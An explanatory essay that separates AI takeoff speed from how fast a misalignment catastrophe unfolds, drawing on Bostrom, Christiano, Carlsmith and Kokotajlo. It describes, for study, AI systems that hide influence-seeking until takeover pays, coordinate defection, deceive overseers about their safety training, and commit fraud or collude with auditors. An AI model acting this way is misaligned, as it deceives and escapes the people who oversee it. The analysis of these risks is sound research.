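# AI takeoff speed and the onset speed of a misalignment catastrophe

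## What takeoff speed and onset speed measure

Takeoff is the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities from roughly human level to far above it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that growth happens. Onset speed is how quickly the harm unfolds if AI systems that pursue the wrong goals cause a catastrophe. People often treat the two speeds as one quantity. Two hypothetical cases show the errors this causes.

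In the first case, takeoff is slow and onset is sudden. AI systems improve steadily for ten years, and each year companies hand them more of the work of running power grids, payments and freight. Then many of the systems start acting against their operators at about the same time, and within three days the grids, banks and supply chains have collapsed. In the second case, takeoff is fast and onset is gradual. One laboratory's systems go from about human level to far beyond it in six months. For the next two years they do useful work and nothing visibly goes wrong. Then harm begins, and it takes years to reach its full extent.

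### Misalignment, superintelligence and catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that people did not intend it to have. This can happen because developers mostly train their systems instead of writing out the systems' goals. Training rewards some behaviour and penalises other behaviour, and the system may learn something close to what the developers intended but not identical to it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a system that its developers penalise for lying. They hope it will learn not to lie, but it may instead learn not to tell lies that they would detect. A test that counts only detected lies would give the same result in both cases.

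A flaw like this could result in nothing worse than a bad product. Carlsmith expects worse because power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system that makes plans has a reason to gain and keep power, whatever its ultimate goal. He compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a misaligned system of the kind he describes would work against the clean-up.

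A misalignment catastrophe is very large, lasting harm from misaligned AI systems. Carlsmith's argument has two thresholds. The first is more than a trillion dollars of damage, at which misaligned power-seeking counts as high-impact. The second is the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity, which could in principle happen without mass deaths. The start and end of such a loss of control would be hard to date, because there would be no casualty count to go by.

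Superintelligence, the usual end point of a takeoff, is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI can pass people at some tasks long before it passes them at others, so neither this threshold nor "human level" is sharp, and any measured length of a takeoff is imprecise.

### Three definitions of takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 6* (2014). Bostrom measures from roughly human-level machine intelligence to "strong superintelligence", which Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) quotes as intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".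 That endpoint is more advanced than being much better than the best individual humans, so the same events can count as a longer takeoff under Bostrom's definition than under another. He also uses "fast" much more strictly than people do now. The six-month leap in the second case is only moderate by his definition, though most people would now call it fast.

Behind the categories is a simple model:

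rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of the task. The higher it is, the less improvement a given amount of effort produces. Bostrom's argument depends on the crossover, the point past which the system's own work, rather than people's, drives most of its further improvement. After the crossover, effort rises with the system's intelligence. If effort is c times intelligence I, and recalcitrance R stays constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69R/c, which could be a day or a century depending on c and R.

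Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace was not persuaded, and in one of her examples a company uses its own product every day but the feedback is too weak to bring it near crossover. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that finding something takes 10% less time. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as quickly.

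In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued against the picture of a breakthrough within a small group and proposed measuring takeoff by world output rather than by the machine itself. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. Takeoff is fast if the one-year doubling comes before the four-year doubling.

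A takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so a "slow" takeoff can still be very fast. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034 and again by 2035, the takeoff would count as slow, even though the whole acceleration would have taken five years.

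*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks through estimates of gross world product for cases that fail the test, where output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. It lists two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never previously doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginnings of agriculture. Records from that far back are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this test.

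An economic test can miss very capable AI. Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the view that world output will never double in a single year, and he notes that this view is compatible with humanity building superintelligent computers. A very capable system would also have no effect on output while it stayed inside a laboratory. If it caused a catastrophe before it changed the economy, the test might never produce a result.

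The label "slow" has caused confusion. In Christiano's slow scenario, weaker AI systems are already transforming the world before the strongest ones arrive, so the acceleration starts earlier and powerful AI may come sooner than in the fast scenario. The 2024 post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean many years are left, and suggests replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp".

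Carlsmith took a third approach and split the concept up. He leaves the start and end levels open, calling them A and B, and separates five things that discussions of takeoff tend to run together:

- A fast takeoff goes from A to B very rapidly.
- A discontinuous takeoff goes from A to B much more rapidly than an extrapolation from history would have predicted.
- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor, possibly the AI system itself, with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
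- An intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth that AI-driven feedback loops produce.
- Recursive self-improvement is one particular system improving itself, then using its better abilities to do so again.

Fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement can each occur without some of the others. Many AI systems working on one another's successors could produce an intelligence explosion in which no single system rewrites itself. A system could also improve itself for a few rounds and then run out of easy gains, which would be recursive self-improvement without an explosion. Carlsmith adds that fast takeoff could happen without feedback loops if there is what Bostrom called a hardware overhang. If the world already has far more computing power than the first human-level program needs, the program's owners can scale it up at once.

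### Smooth growth can be fast

The distinction between speed and discontinuity is the easiest of Carlsmith's distinctions to miss. Suppose a measure of AI capability has doubled every month for two years, and superintelligence lies at 64 times human level on this measure. At that rate, AI will go from human level to superintelligence in six doublings, or six months. Most people would call that a fast takeoff, but it involves no jump in capability, and anyone who had extended the trend could have predicted the month when AI would reach superintelligence.

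Barnett quotes Grace's definition of a discontinuity, which makes the difference measurable. A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. In the example, each month brings one month's worth of progress, so there is no discontinuity. The opposite case would be a measure that rises by 1% a year for decades, gains 20% overnight when somebody finds a better method, and then returns to 1% a year. That gain equals about 18 years of earlier progress, which is a large discontinuity by Grace's definition. But if superintelligence is a hundredfold improvement away, it is still more than four centuries off at that rate.

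Whether a takeoff is discontinuous also depends on which period of the past a forecaster extrapolates from, while its duration does not. As Barnett notes, technology progressed much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have underestimated progress in the nineteenth. Two people who extrapolate from different periods can therefore agree on every date in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was discontinuous.

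### Onset speed

Onset speed is how fast the harm unfolds, from the first large-scale harm to its full extent. This takes three days in the first of the two opening cases and years in the second. The two quiet years in the second case do not count, because onset speed excludes the wait before the first harm. Onset speed is also separate from the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent the catastrophe. That point may pass before anyone has been hurt.

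None of the three definitions of takeoff measures onset speed. Bostrom's covers the time until the machine reaches a certain level, but not what it does next. Christiano's is based on doublings of output, so it would not distinguish a three-day collapse from a thirty-year decline. Carlsmith's concentrated takeoff comes closest, since it concerns who ends up with the powerful systems, but it doesn't cover what those systems then do or how long that takes. Barnett's catalogue includes several more definitions, such as Tobias Baumann's, which measures how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity. That share could grow for a long time with or without harm.

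Some looser descriptions of takeoff include the harm. AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, which is at least partly a claim about who is in control. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the idea of a very fast takeoff, goes further and describes an AI that becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent in days or hours "and then dismantle[s] humanity". Harm is part of this definition, but the days or hours refer only to the growth in intelligence. The description doesn't specify how long the dismantling takes, so it would fit one that took an afternoon or thirty years.

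### The story that joined the two speeds

That description comes from the best-known early account of AI catastrophe, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for the moment when an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably and its capabilities rise sharply. In Hanson's summary of the claim some years later, a cheap, unnoticed AI with little initial ability, developed as a small project in a basement, could become powerful enough to take over the world in about a weekend. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning at under 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

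Steven Byrnes gives a fuller version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. The system is indifferent to whether humans live or die, the world is unprepared, and human extinction rapidly follows. Byrnes says most AI safety researchers now regard this story as extremely unlikely or already refuted. He still defends most of it, though he does not think the growth in capability would require recursive self-improvement.

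In this story, takeoff is as fast as possible, onset is as sudden as possible, and onset immediately follows takeoff. Someone who has only this story in mind doesn't need separate terms for the two. They can use "fast takeoff" for the whole scene, and "slow takeoff" then seems to rule out sudden harm. Academic writing can also blend takeoff and onset. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes rapid gains in capability as an AI becoming able to take control of the world "before any human can react", which measures how fast the AI's capability grows against how fast people could respond to an attack. In 2019, Christiano's *What failure looks like* called a surprise seizure of power by one system the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, then described other kinds of failure.

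Yet the people who told this story did not always need both a fast takeoff and a sudden attack. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the core argument did not require a one-week foom and would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky's reply, which depends on secrecy, was that the growth would still be local and that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. A two-year takeoff is about a hundred times longer than a one-week takeoff, but the attack at the end can be just as sudden.

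The catastrophe can also take a long time to follow once AI is capable of causing it. An AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and chip factories. Byrnes thinks a capable system could manage without them after very little preparation, so he expects the harm to follow quickly. For readers who doubt this, he also describes a slower version in which AI manoeuvres its way into power, the world keeps building chips and robots for a few decades, and humans die out only after that.

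## A timeline that keeps the two speeds apart

Six dates are enough to describe both a takeoff and the catastrophe that may go with it:

1. Human-level AI: AI systems first roughly match people at most cognitive tasks.
2. Superintelligence.
3. The danger date: AI systems first become able to cause the catastrophe in question.
4. The point of no return.
5. The first large-scale harm.
6. The full extent of the harm.

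Only some of these events have to happen in this order. Human-level AI comes before superintelligence, and the harm can't begin before the danger date. But the danger date may come years before superintelligence, and the point of no return can come almost anywhere in the timeline.

Takeoff duration, D, runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, and a short D is a fast takeoff. The lag, L, runs from the danger date to the first large-scale harm. The unfolding time, U, runs from that harm to its full extent, and a short U is a sudden onset. The literature has no standard symbols for these intervals, so D, L and U are new shorthand.

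D does not determine U, because the two intervals have no date in common. A takeoff of any length, whether a week or a century, is logically consistent with harm that takes an hour or harm that takes a generation. This follows from the definitions alone. In practice, the same causes might still tend to shorten both intervals, but showing this would require evidence.

D does affect when the catastrophe comes. If G is the time from human-level AI to the danger date, then

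time from human-level AI to the full extent of the harm = G + L + U

If only a superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, G is at least as long as D, so a faster takeoff can bring the catastrophe closer even if L and U stay the same. If much weaker systems could cause it, D may hardly matter.

### Soft dates

The thresholds for human-level AI and superintelligence are both blurry, so Ajeya Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence measuring takeoff by how much fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft advance in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. In the fast takeoff Cotra describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes. Then centuries' worth of new technology arrives in months, weeks or days. The same takeoff would therefore have an earlier date if measured by AI capability than if measured by physical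 technology.

The danger date depends on what AI systems have access to as well as on how capable they are. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the closest published concept, a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state once a sufficiently capable system has, or could get for itself, the resources and permissions it would need to cause a loss of control. After that, only a catalyst is needed, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Society can enter this state because people give AI wide access to a power grid or an army, or because an AI system gets around its restrictions. A company that withholds permissions can therefore postpone the danger date without changing the model, as long as the system can't obtain the access by itself.

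Stix and colleagues think most paths out of the state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. They want testing, monitoring and constraints to prevent that indefinitely, which would make L endless. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how long L would be without those measures.

### Two worked cases

The two invented cases below put dates on the kinds of catastrophe that opened the previous section. Both clocks start at human-level AI.

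| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger date | Year 6 | Month 6 |
| Superintelligence | Year 10 | Month 6 |
| First large-scale harm | Year 8 | Month 30 |
| Full extent of the harm | Year 8, three days later | Month 54 |
| D (takeoff duration) | 10 years | 6 months |
| L (lag) | 2 years | 2 years |
| U (unfolding time) | 3 days | 2 years |

In case A, AI runs enough of the world's infrastructure by year 6 to be able to wreck it, but the collapse comes only in year 8. In case B, AI becomes dangerous the moment it becomes superintelligent.

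D is 20 times shorter in case B than in case A, while U is more than 240 times longer. L is the same in both.

The catastrophe in case A comes two years before superintelligence. If the collapse also destroyed the chip factories, superintelligence might never arrive, and D would only be the time the takeoff would have taken. Case B has a gradual onset, but it reaches the full extent of the harm four and a half years after human-level AI, compared with eight years in case A.

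Delayed harm is easy to confuse with gradual harm, because a long L and a long U both put the worst of the damage far in the future. Suppose we know only that a catastrophe was complete ten years after the danger date. The harm may have begun the day after that date and grown for ten years, or there may have been almost ten years of calm and then a one-day collapse. Only the growing harm is a gradual onset. Five years in, it would already have done serious damage, and people would have a reason to try to stop the rest. If the harm were delayed instead, people at that point would see nothing wrong and might reasonably conclude that the AI systems were safe.

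### The point of no return

None of the three intervals starts or ends at the point of no return. The term comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), he defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He had career planning in mind, since a plan that takes ten years to produce results is a poor one if the point of no return is five years away, even if AI will not control anything for another twenty.

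Kokotajlo gives three examples in which the point of no return comes before AI holds political power:

- A developer has a superhuman AI agent under containment, but nobody knows how to align it. Competitors are about to build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Conquering the world might still take the AI years.
- Weak, specialised AI systems have spread through the economy. Capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and AI makes so much money that slowing it down is politically impossible.
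- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government or company will take AI risk seriously.

In the third example, no AI system can cause the catastrophe yet, so the point of no return comes before the danger date.

The date also depends on who is trying to turn back. A few researchers may have run out of options while a government could still order data centres to shut down. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose influence over several years rather than on a single day, and that the loss might already have begun.

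Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a different test in *My AI Opinions* (2026). He puts the point of no return at the time when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This is closer to a danger date, because humanity could pass it unharmed if the AI had no such wish. Kokotajlo's third example probably wouldn't qualify, since no AI in it controls anything.

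Alexander also estimates several intervals, all starting from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to produce a century of technological progress in one year will follow within ten years, and a 25% chance that it will follow within two. For his point of no return, he gives a 50% chance of less than ten years and a 25% chance of less than three. He describes the point-of-no-return estimate as a rough attempt to multiply some of the others, so the matching medians aren't independent evidence that takeoff and the point of no return go together. He does not estimate how long the harm itself would take.

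The time between the point of no return and the full extent of the harm also depends on the kind of catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes two sequences. In the first, AI's harmful effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then recovery fails. In the second, people hand consequential decisions to AI, their influence erodes, and eventually they have no realistic way to get it back, which leaves them permanently disempowered. Because losing any realistic way to regain influence is itself the catastrophe in the second sequence, the point of no return and the full extent of the harm fall at almost the same time.

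Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in such a sequence needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. The same applies to the timeline, where L and U still need their own arguments even if there is a good one that D will be six months.

### Why economic growth does not date the point of no return

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that economic growth may lag behind the AI developments this test is meant to track.

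AI will speed up the economy only after it has certain capabilities, and after a delay while companies build products and put them to use. It will bring about a point of no return only after it has a possibly different set of capabilities, and after a different delay. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the two events will come close together. They would have to show that the two sets of capabilities arrive at similar times and that the delays are similar, or that the differences cancel out.

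Suppose the capabilities that can transform the economy arrive in 2030 and take six years to accelerate growth in world output. The capabilities that can cause a point of no return arrive in 2033 but take only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2034, two years before growth accelerates, even though the economically transformative capabilities arrived first.

The second delay might be shorter because a political or military takeover can take less time than speeding up the whole economy, which involves designing products, building factories and competing with established firms. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. AI also has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to automate a large share of jobs, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still effectively control a political faction.

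The AI may not need to take over at first. Kokotajlo points out that neutralising the opposition would be enough, and in 2020 he took the opposition to be a small group of researchers and bloggers. An AI whose safety training had failed would only have to persuade the authorities that the training had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.

Not all of his other routes to an early point of no return need an AI with plans of its own. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so it never boosts growth. A company or government that dismisses the risk might use AI tools to win the argument. New technology might give many more people access to weapons of mass destruction. Or research might speed up so much that a far more dangerous invention appears before an earlier one has spread through the economy.

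These routes show that the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. Kokotajlo thinks this order is reasonably likely, but grants that the point of no return might instead coincide with the acceleration or come years later. He also sketches a dilemma for people who rely on economic measures. If all the important AI skills arrive together, AI may go from useless to overwhelming too quickly for anyone to see a warning in growth figures. If they arrive separately, the skills that matter for growth could come before or after the skills that matter for control.

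### Two crossed scenarios

Kokotajlo judges whether a takeoff is slow by how much warning people get and how widely AI is spread among competing projects. He describes two scenarios in which the economic test gives the opposite answer.

In the first scenario, new technology takes years to spread through the economy. AI systems that could boost growth exist well before any that could cause a point of no return. They are already very profitable, so everyone is alarmed about AI, there are plenty of smaller failures to learn from, and many different projects are competing. Then someone builds a deceptive AI with general human-level abilities, which can neutralise its opponents very quickly. The point of no return passes before growth accelerates. Soon afterwards research speeds up sharply, and annual world growth jumps from 3% to 300% with no intermediate period at 30%. The takeoff is slow by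 Kokotajlo's standard and fast by Christiano's.

In the second scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. Together they scale up existing designs until they have a human-level AI. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it quickly neutralises its opponents. But at $10,000 per hour of subjective thought, it is too expensive to transform the economy, and it still has to get more computing power and work around restrictions. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is fast by Kokotajlo's standard and slow by Christiano's.

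In both scenarios, the point of no return is separate from economic growth. Neither has a definite U. In the second, the AI could spend decades easing people out of power or kill them all in an afternoon, and the growth figures up to that point would be the same either way.

### The European conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European empires. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be following its ancient trend. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 it was too late for the rest of the world to do much about Western dominance. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, its conquests could likewise come before economic growth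 accelerates.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post disputed the dates, arguing that world averages hide what happened in the leading countries. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was historically high. Over the 6,000 years to AD 1000, it would have increased a population roughly 4,000-fold, whereas common estimates are nearer 50-fold. On this reading, growth was already accelerating during the conquests.

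Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. He answered with figures for world output in which an observer could not have been confident that something had changed until about 1700, when the decisive events were already over. But he ended the exchange by saying that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. It still supports the weaker point that world output can be a late signal, although national figures might have given an earlier one.

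### Slow takeoff as a set of conditions

Kokotajlo proposed to drop the economic test and call a takeoff slower the more fully it meets five conditions in the period before the first potential point of no return:

- Warning shots: smaller alignment failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- Heterogeneity: the important AI systems differ from one another, rather than all being adjusted copies of one model.
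- Risk awareness: far more people are far more worried about AI than before.
- Multipolarity: several projects share in the progress, rather than one or two being far ahead.
- Craziness: many important things are happening quickly, and the strategic situation is no longer the one people expected.

Some of the conditions can hold without the others, and Kokotajlo thinks his definition is useful partly because it makes people ask which ones will hold. Later in the same forum discussion, he accepted that the list was incomplete.

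None of the five is a length of time. A six-month takeoff with several competing projects, a frightened public and a string of accidents could score as fairly slow, while a ten-year takeoff inside one secret laboratory would score as fast. The list may be a good guide to how well prepared people will be, but it doesn't measure D. It doesn't measure U either, since it covers only the period before the point of no return. So "slow" is clearer when it just means a long D.

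Kokotajlo answers three objections. The first is that any stand-in for the point of no return will be imperfect, and world output is at least concrete and easy to measure. He replies that he would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and he expects people to find better measures.

The second objection is that big commercial uses of AI will surely come before the point of no return, so the value of AI companies might work as a measure. Kokotajlo agrees that it would be significantly better than world output. This concession matters because investors can react to expected profits years before the profits appear in growth figures, so a financial measure could avoid much of the delay his argument relies on.

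The third objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some acceleration in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30% (an illustrative figure), and that by then it could plausibly do enough to cause at least one kind of point of no return. This keeps his preferred order possible, with the point of no return first, but gives no reason to think that the dangerous tasks will be among the first 30% automated rather than the last.

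### Where the clock starts

Whether a catastrophe counts as sudden or gradual depends on which date starts the clock, as adding a point of no return to the two worked cases shows. In case A, AI-driven propaganda has made any restriction on AI politically impossible by year 4, two years before the danger date. In case B, people could still have stopped the harm until month 42, halfway through it. From the first large-scale harm to the full extent of the harm, case A takes three days and case B takes two years. Measured from the point of no return instead, case A takes four years and case B takes one, which makes case B the more sudden catastrophe.

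Published scenarios have the same ambiguity. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), humans probably lose their last chance of control in December 2027, and AI kills most of them within hours in mid-2030. The catastrophe lasts about two and a half years if it starts with the loss of control, or less than a day if it starts with the killing.

People also disagree about what counts as harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts the more common view, that losing control over AI is a hazardous state that may lead to harm, with a view it attributes to Gomez, that losing control is itself a harm, whatever follows. If people in case B quietly lost control in month 8, then on the second view L would fall from two years to two months and U would rise from two years to almost four.

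U starts at the first large-scale harm of any kind. Starting at the first death looks more objective, but it can make a gradual catastrophe seem much shorter. If the harm in case B were purely economic until month 50, counting from the first death would reduce its measured length from two years to four months. A loss of control that killed nobody would have no starting point at all. Counting from the first large-scale harm still requires a judgement about what is large. Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage is one option, though it would miss a loss of power that cost nobody any money.

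## How slow progress can end in sudden failure

Four published accounts describe how a sudden catastrophe could follow a slow takeoff, even though a slow takeoff gives people years to notice and fix problems. In each, something accumulates over years of steady progress without doing much visible harm, and then a comparatively small change triggers the catastrophe. None gives a figure for the unfolding time, U, so the case for a sudden onset depends on the mechanism.

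### Good behaviour that lasts while it pays

The second part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* begins with training, in which developers try an enormous number of variations on a system and keep the ones that score well. Some variations may seek influence, and if they understand their situation they will score well too, because systems need a good score to be deployed and gain influence. Developers therefore can't tell from the score whether a system seeks influence.

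Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Like Carlsmith, he worries that many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system in small steps, so it may settle on roughly the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

Suppose some influence-seeking AI systems are deployed undetected. For years they gain more by being useful than by rebelling, so they run companies, give sensible policy advice and look harmless. A few misjudge their position and act too early. An automated corporation absconds with money, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources to stop people from decommissioning it. People deal with these cases and go on handing over more of the economy. If people are good at catching small failures,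 they may never see a medium-sized one.

The threshold in Christiano's story is the point at which society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems fail at about the same time. Before that point, people would shut down or retrain a system that rebelled, but afterward a rebellion could succeed. Crossing the threshold changes the best way for the system to pursue its goals, even though the goals stay the same.

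A made-up example shows how abruptly behaviour can change. Suppose continued cooperation is worth 60 to a system, a successful takeover is worth 100 and a failed one is worth nothing. Rebelling is then the better option only if its chance of success is above 60%. As society's dependence on AI grows, that chance might rise from 5% to 20% to 50% over several years. The system would behave perfectly throughout, so nobody studying its record would see any deterioration before it rebelled at 61%.

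Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Society's ability to recover declines over years, and a crisis temporarily reduces it further, so the first moment when recovery is impossible will probably fall within a crisis. The crisis also creates a local shock that makes a few automated systems go wrong, which changes conditions for the systems around them. Those systems then face situations unlike anything in their training and fail too, while frightened people make matters worse. The onset is sudden because the systems are already connected and running things. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but after this one they would still face capable influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove.

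Such a failure could be an accident or a coup. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a large failure needs no deliberate coordination. Systems that share models, data or instructions can make the same error, and one action can start a cascade that continues after the AI has stopped acting. Kokotajlo favors the coup interpretation. In the discussion below his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he describes powerful AI systems deciding that the time has come to join together and overturn the old order. Fragile connections are enough to cause an accident, but a coup requires many systems to act together, and some readers of Christiano's post doubted that they would.

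### Would the systems police one another?

In the comments below the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. Ngo compared them to the world's leaders, who could perhaps already do irreparable damage by all launching coups at once. That doesn't make simultaneous coups likely, because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or bind themselves to a deal. In the example above, a system that already had great influence might value the status quo at 95 instead of 60, and would then need a 95% chance of success before rebelling was worthwhile.

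Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the status quo might be worth less to these systems than it seems. They might expect people to take away their influence eventually. They might also expect to seize resources during the catastrophe, or to gain more power from desperate people in return for help. Dai added that a joint failure doesn't need especially strong coordination, and gave the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords. Dai thinks most leaders today refrain from coups because they can't see what they would gain.

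Ngo then narrowed the question to whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would benefit from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. Ngo thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each had about as much as a country. Dai asked whether AI would not cross that line eventually. Ngo answered that it probably would, but with a lot of uncertainty, because it depends on factors such as whether attack is easier than defence and what share of the powerful systems are mostly aligned.

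Christiano (2023) gave a fuller reply four years after the post, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He agrees that one misbehaving system is not generally a problem in a world full of AI, because others will oppose it or report it. It therefore makes sense for a system to join a takeover only if the others will join too. As in a human revolt, two situations are stable. Either each system expects the rest to crush a rebel, so none rebels, or each expects the rest to take part, so nothing deters any of them. The same systems could be in either situation, so their policing one another today is weak evidence that they will do so in a crisis.

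Christiano describes several things that could turn the first situation into the second. A war would make it harder for people to notice problems and respond. Strange behaviour by a few systems could convince other systems that humans were losing control, and each new defector would make that more plausible. Systems might also tell one another that the time was right. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer early defectors it would take to start one.

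Whether defection spreads among AI systems can depend on very small differences between them. Suppose that one of 100 systems will defect in a crisis whatever the others do. The second will join when it sees one defector, the third when it sees two, and so on up to the last, which waits for 99. In a crisis, all 100 will defect. If the second system were slightly more cautious and also waited for two defectors, the first would defect alone and the other 99 could stop it. An inspector who tested the systems one at a time would find the two groups almost identical.

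Research on people can't be used to forecast where such a threshold would lie, because the estimates vary too widely and none of the cases studied resembles an AI takeover. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a paper on collective behaviour among AI agents, collects estimates of how large a minority must be to change what a whole group does. In controlled experiments with human players, the figure was 25%. Real-world estimates range from 0.3%, for some linguistic, political and social changes, to 30–40%, for gender representation in leadership.

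Ngo's objection is weaker if the systems are copies of one model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts human plotters, who meet resistance and have to coordinate, with a single entrenched AI that could act in many places at once. Copies that reason alike would come close to this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds a theoretical result about copies, based on a model of AI lineages. Members of a lineage that act independently can hedge its risks, because some can stay aligned while others pursue their own ends. This hedge disappears when they all take the same action, and alignment is then harder to sustain in at least one version of the model.

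*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as its historical parallel. President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the congressional vote that March, up from 36% in 1970. Six months later the military overthrew him, ending 46 years of democratic rule. The coalition's growing support did not indicate what the army would do. Because soldiers have a chain of command, the coup is better evidence of how suddenly a takeover can happen than of whether separate AI systems would join one.

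The replies show only that mutual policing could break down, not that it would. The objection remains strong if the important systems come from many developers, have different goals and are each about as powerful as a company. Another commenter complained that the story leaves out details needed to judge it. For example, it doesn't specify whether AI must control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure is irrecoverable, or how well the systems must cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one by one. Christiano himself thought in 2023 that humanity would probably be fine if every deep-learning system of the time turned against it at once.

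### Patches that leave one way to fail

In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI systems pursue what training rewarded them for, which is producing results that people will judge to be good, including in hindsight. The failure does not require any system to have a secret goal. "Outer" in the title means that the fault lies in the goal the developers trained for, which the systems learned correctly.

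AI comes to run factories, shipping, investment and weapons design. At first people understand what it is doing. Later they can judge it only by results, such as whether the profits arrive and whether the cities survive in war games. The early failures are easy to recognise:

- A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme.
- A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist.
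- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after corrupting its communications so that everything there looks fine.

Developers respond by measuring more. They penalise fraud that comes to light later, replace false accounts with corrected ones, and check a city's reports against satellite images. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others record it. Each fix works, and people are richer and healthier than ever. But it also trains the systems to avoid what people will eventually detect and dislike, which isn't quite the same as avoiding harm.

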